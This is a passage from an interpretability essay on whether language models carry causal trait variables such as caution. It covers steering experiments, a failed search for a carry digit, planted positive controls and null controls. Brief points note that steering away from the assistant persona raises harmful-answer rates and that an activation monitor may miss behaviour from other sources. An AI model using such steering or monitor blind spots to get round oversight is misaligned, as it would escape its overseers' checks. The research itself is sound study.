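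The behavioral evidence is less clear than the angles. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than the English axis. That difference is small, but steering in this direction had only a modest effect overall, raising the rate from 51.1% to 57.7% at one strength. Strong steering toward the assistant worked about equally well with either axis. Much of a vector made from average differences has no effect on behavior, so the angle between two such vectors is weak evidence that the languages use different variables.

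### The carry that a search did not find

A null result may settle little, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* shows. The study searched for a carried digit in two training stages of Olmo 3 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning when it adds. In each pair of four-digit problems, the carry into one column was 0 in one problem and 1 in the other. Swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap that did nothing would score 0%, compared with 50% in the caution example.

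The search trained on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 tuning pairs to choose among layers and positions, and was then tested on 64 new pairs. The swap gave the predicted answer for one test pair at the earlier stage (1.6%) and eight at the later one (12.5%). It replaced about half of the 4,096 dimensions, enough to transfer much more than the carry. At the earlier stage, it preserved all the other digits in only 62.5% of cases. Scores on the tuning pairs were also low (3.1% and 9.4%), so the test pairs were not unusually difficult.

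Copying whole activation vectors did no better. Replacing the layer 27 activations at the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the complete predicted answer. Yet probes at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71 to 74% accuracy on average, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The activations therefore contained some information about the carry, but none of the interventions controlled it reliably.

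*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* rightly draws a narrow conclusion from its failed search for the carry, because the results can't distinguish between several explanations. The model might distribute the carry over many places, store it non-linearly, or not add by carrying at all. The search might also have covered the wrong places or been poorly trained.

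Another experiment in the study suggests that the carry may pass through the written reasoning. Blocking the later model's attention to a statement that applied a carry disrupted its answers little more than blocking a random statement. Also blocking the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted them clearly more than blocking a random pair. The blocking also disturbed other digits, so the effect may not be due to the carry alone. Still, a model that has written "carry the 1" can attend to those words later, which makes it less necessary to keep the carry in the activations at any one position.

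Traits could pass through text in the same way. If a model first writes "I should be careful with this folder", that sentence can make the rest of its output cautious, so a swap at a single later position will probably fail. This is another reason to begin with prompts that ask for the answer immediately.

### Planting a variable to test the search

To find out how often a search would succeed, researchers need a *positive control*, a case in which they know the variable exists. They can create one with *interchange intervention training*, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. DAS adjusts the subspace and leaves the network unchanged. In interchange intervention training, researchers instead choose the place in advance, swap activations there, compare each output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.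 If the error reaches zero on every pair, the high-level model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

The small network that scored 81.25% illustrates this. It should output "true" only if both inputs are true, and it computes

H1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

H2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

with the output "true" if H1 + H2 − 1 is greater than 0. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Copying the first variable from the source makes both inputs true in the high-level model. In the network, H1 becomes 0.45 and H2 stays at 0.50, so the total is −0.05 and the output is wrongly "false". One training update raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changes the output weights and the threshold. The same swap now gives a total of 0.13, so the output is "true". All 32 swaps now succeed, and the network's ordinary answers are the same as before.

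For a caution test, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Copy the language model and choose a layer, a position and a small random subspace.
2. Train the copy until swaps of that subspace follow the caution model on new prompts, while its unmodified answers stay correct.
3. Swap the planted subspace directly to confirm that it works.
4. Give the copy to colleagues who don't know the location, and have them run the same search that failed on the original model.
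5. Repeat with other locations and count how often they find the subspace.

A failed test on the original model is strong evidence against a variable of the planted kind if the test detects the planted variable in nine out of ten copies, but very weak evidence if it does so in only two.

Ordinary interchange intervention training may leave the model's old source of caution working alongside the new one. A stricter version also trains everything outside the planted mechanism to have no effect on the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used it to build *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers with known mechanisms for checking interpretability methods.

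A planted variable is probably easier to find than a natural one, because training gives it a clean form in a single place. Researchers should therefore also plant weaker variables and ones spread over several positions, and report how often the search finds each type. If the detection rate is high only for the cleanest type, a failed test would be evidence only against variables of that type.

Nadaf reports a null result with a working control. According to one explanation of emergent misalignment, the model's loss is unusually flat along the persona subspace, so training can move the model in that direction with little increase in loss. Nadaf measured the exponent with which loss rises with distance. An exponent of 2 is normal, and a higher one means a flatter direction. The exponent for the persona subspace was 2.001. The same procedure gave 4.00 for an artificial case with a known exponent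 of 4, so it would very likely have detected a flat direction.

Controls can fail too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checked an interpretability test by removing directions that should matter for predicting a particular concept. The test detected 79% and 100% of these directions at two layers of a small Pythia model, but 55% and 7% at two layers of a larger one. In 93% of the cases at the layer with 7% detection, removing the direction harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions. The control had failed there, so the low detection rate doesn't show that the test is insensitive. The paper relies only on the results from the smaller model. The third step of the procedure above guards against mistaking a failed control for an insensitive test.

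### What happens to the claim about the trait

Even if a search that reliably finds planted variables fails to find a caution variable in the original model, a caution questionnaire might still predict what the model does with files. This could happen if training instilled careful answers and careful habits together. Those predictions may be enough for someone choosing between two models.

Such predictions need separate evidence. Meyer and colleagues traced most differences between models' questionnaire profiles to response bias. *From Representations to Behaviors* cites research in which persona prompts changed how models described themselves but had little effect on how they behaved in concrete situations.

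A failed test would weaken the causal claim that the model asks before deleting a folder *because* it is cautious. On the causal theory of validity, it would also undermine the claim that the questionnaire measures caution in that model. An auditor would then have to test each kind of situation separately. A developer who corrects the model's boldness in handling payments couldn't assume that its medical advice will improve too. And a monitor that tracks one direction in the activations may miss bold behavior that has another source.

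Many people who use trait words don't intend the causal claim. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" for patterns in questionnaire answers and explicitly doesn't treat them as evidence of traits in the human sense. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) studies models' dispositions as observable regularities in their choices when constructing stories. On this view, having four separate careful habits is enough to make a model cautious. Similarly, a street can be quiet at night because it has no bars, its residents are elderly and a bypass takes the traffic. Although no single thing produces the quiet, it is real and worth knowing about before renting an apartment there.

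A failed swap can't refute this view, just as it can't refute Ward and colleagues' behavioral definition of traits. Only behavior could count against it, such as a supposedly cautious model becoming reckless whenever someone rephrased the request. But a failed test limits what one can infer from the regularity. If a bar opens on a quiet street, the street may become noisy although its residents are as elderly as before. Likewise, further training could remove a model's care with files and leave its medical warnings intact. People who hold this view should expect such partial changes, and they need evidence from many situations before they apply the trait word to a new situation.

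*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines personas as stable dispositional profiles that one can recognize again. It separately proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that shape a model's behavior in most or all contexts. If the test failed but its control worked, that would be evidence against a gateway feature for the trait, but the model could still have the dispositional profile.
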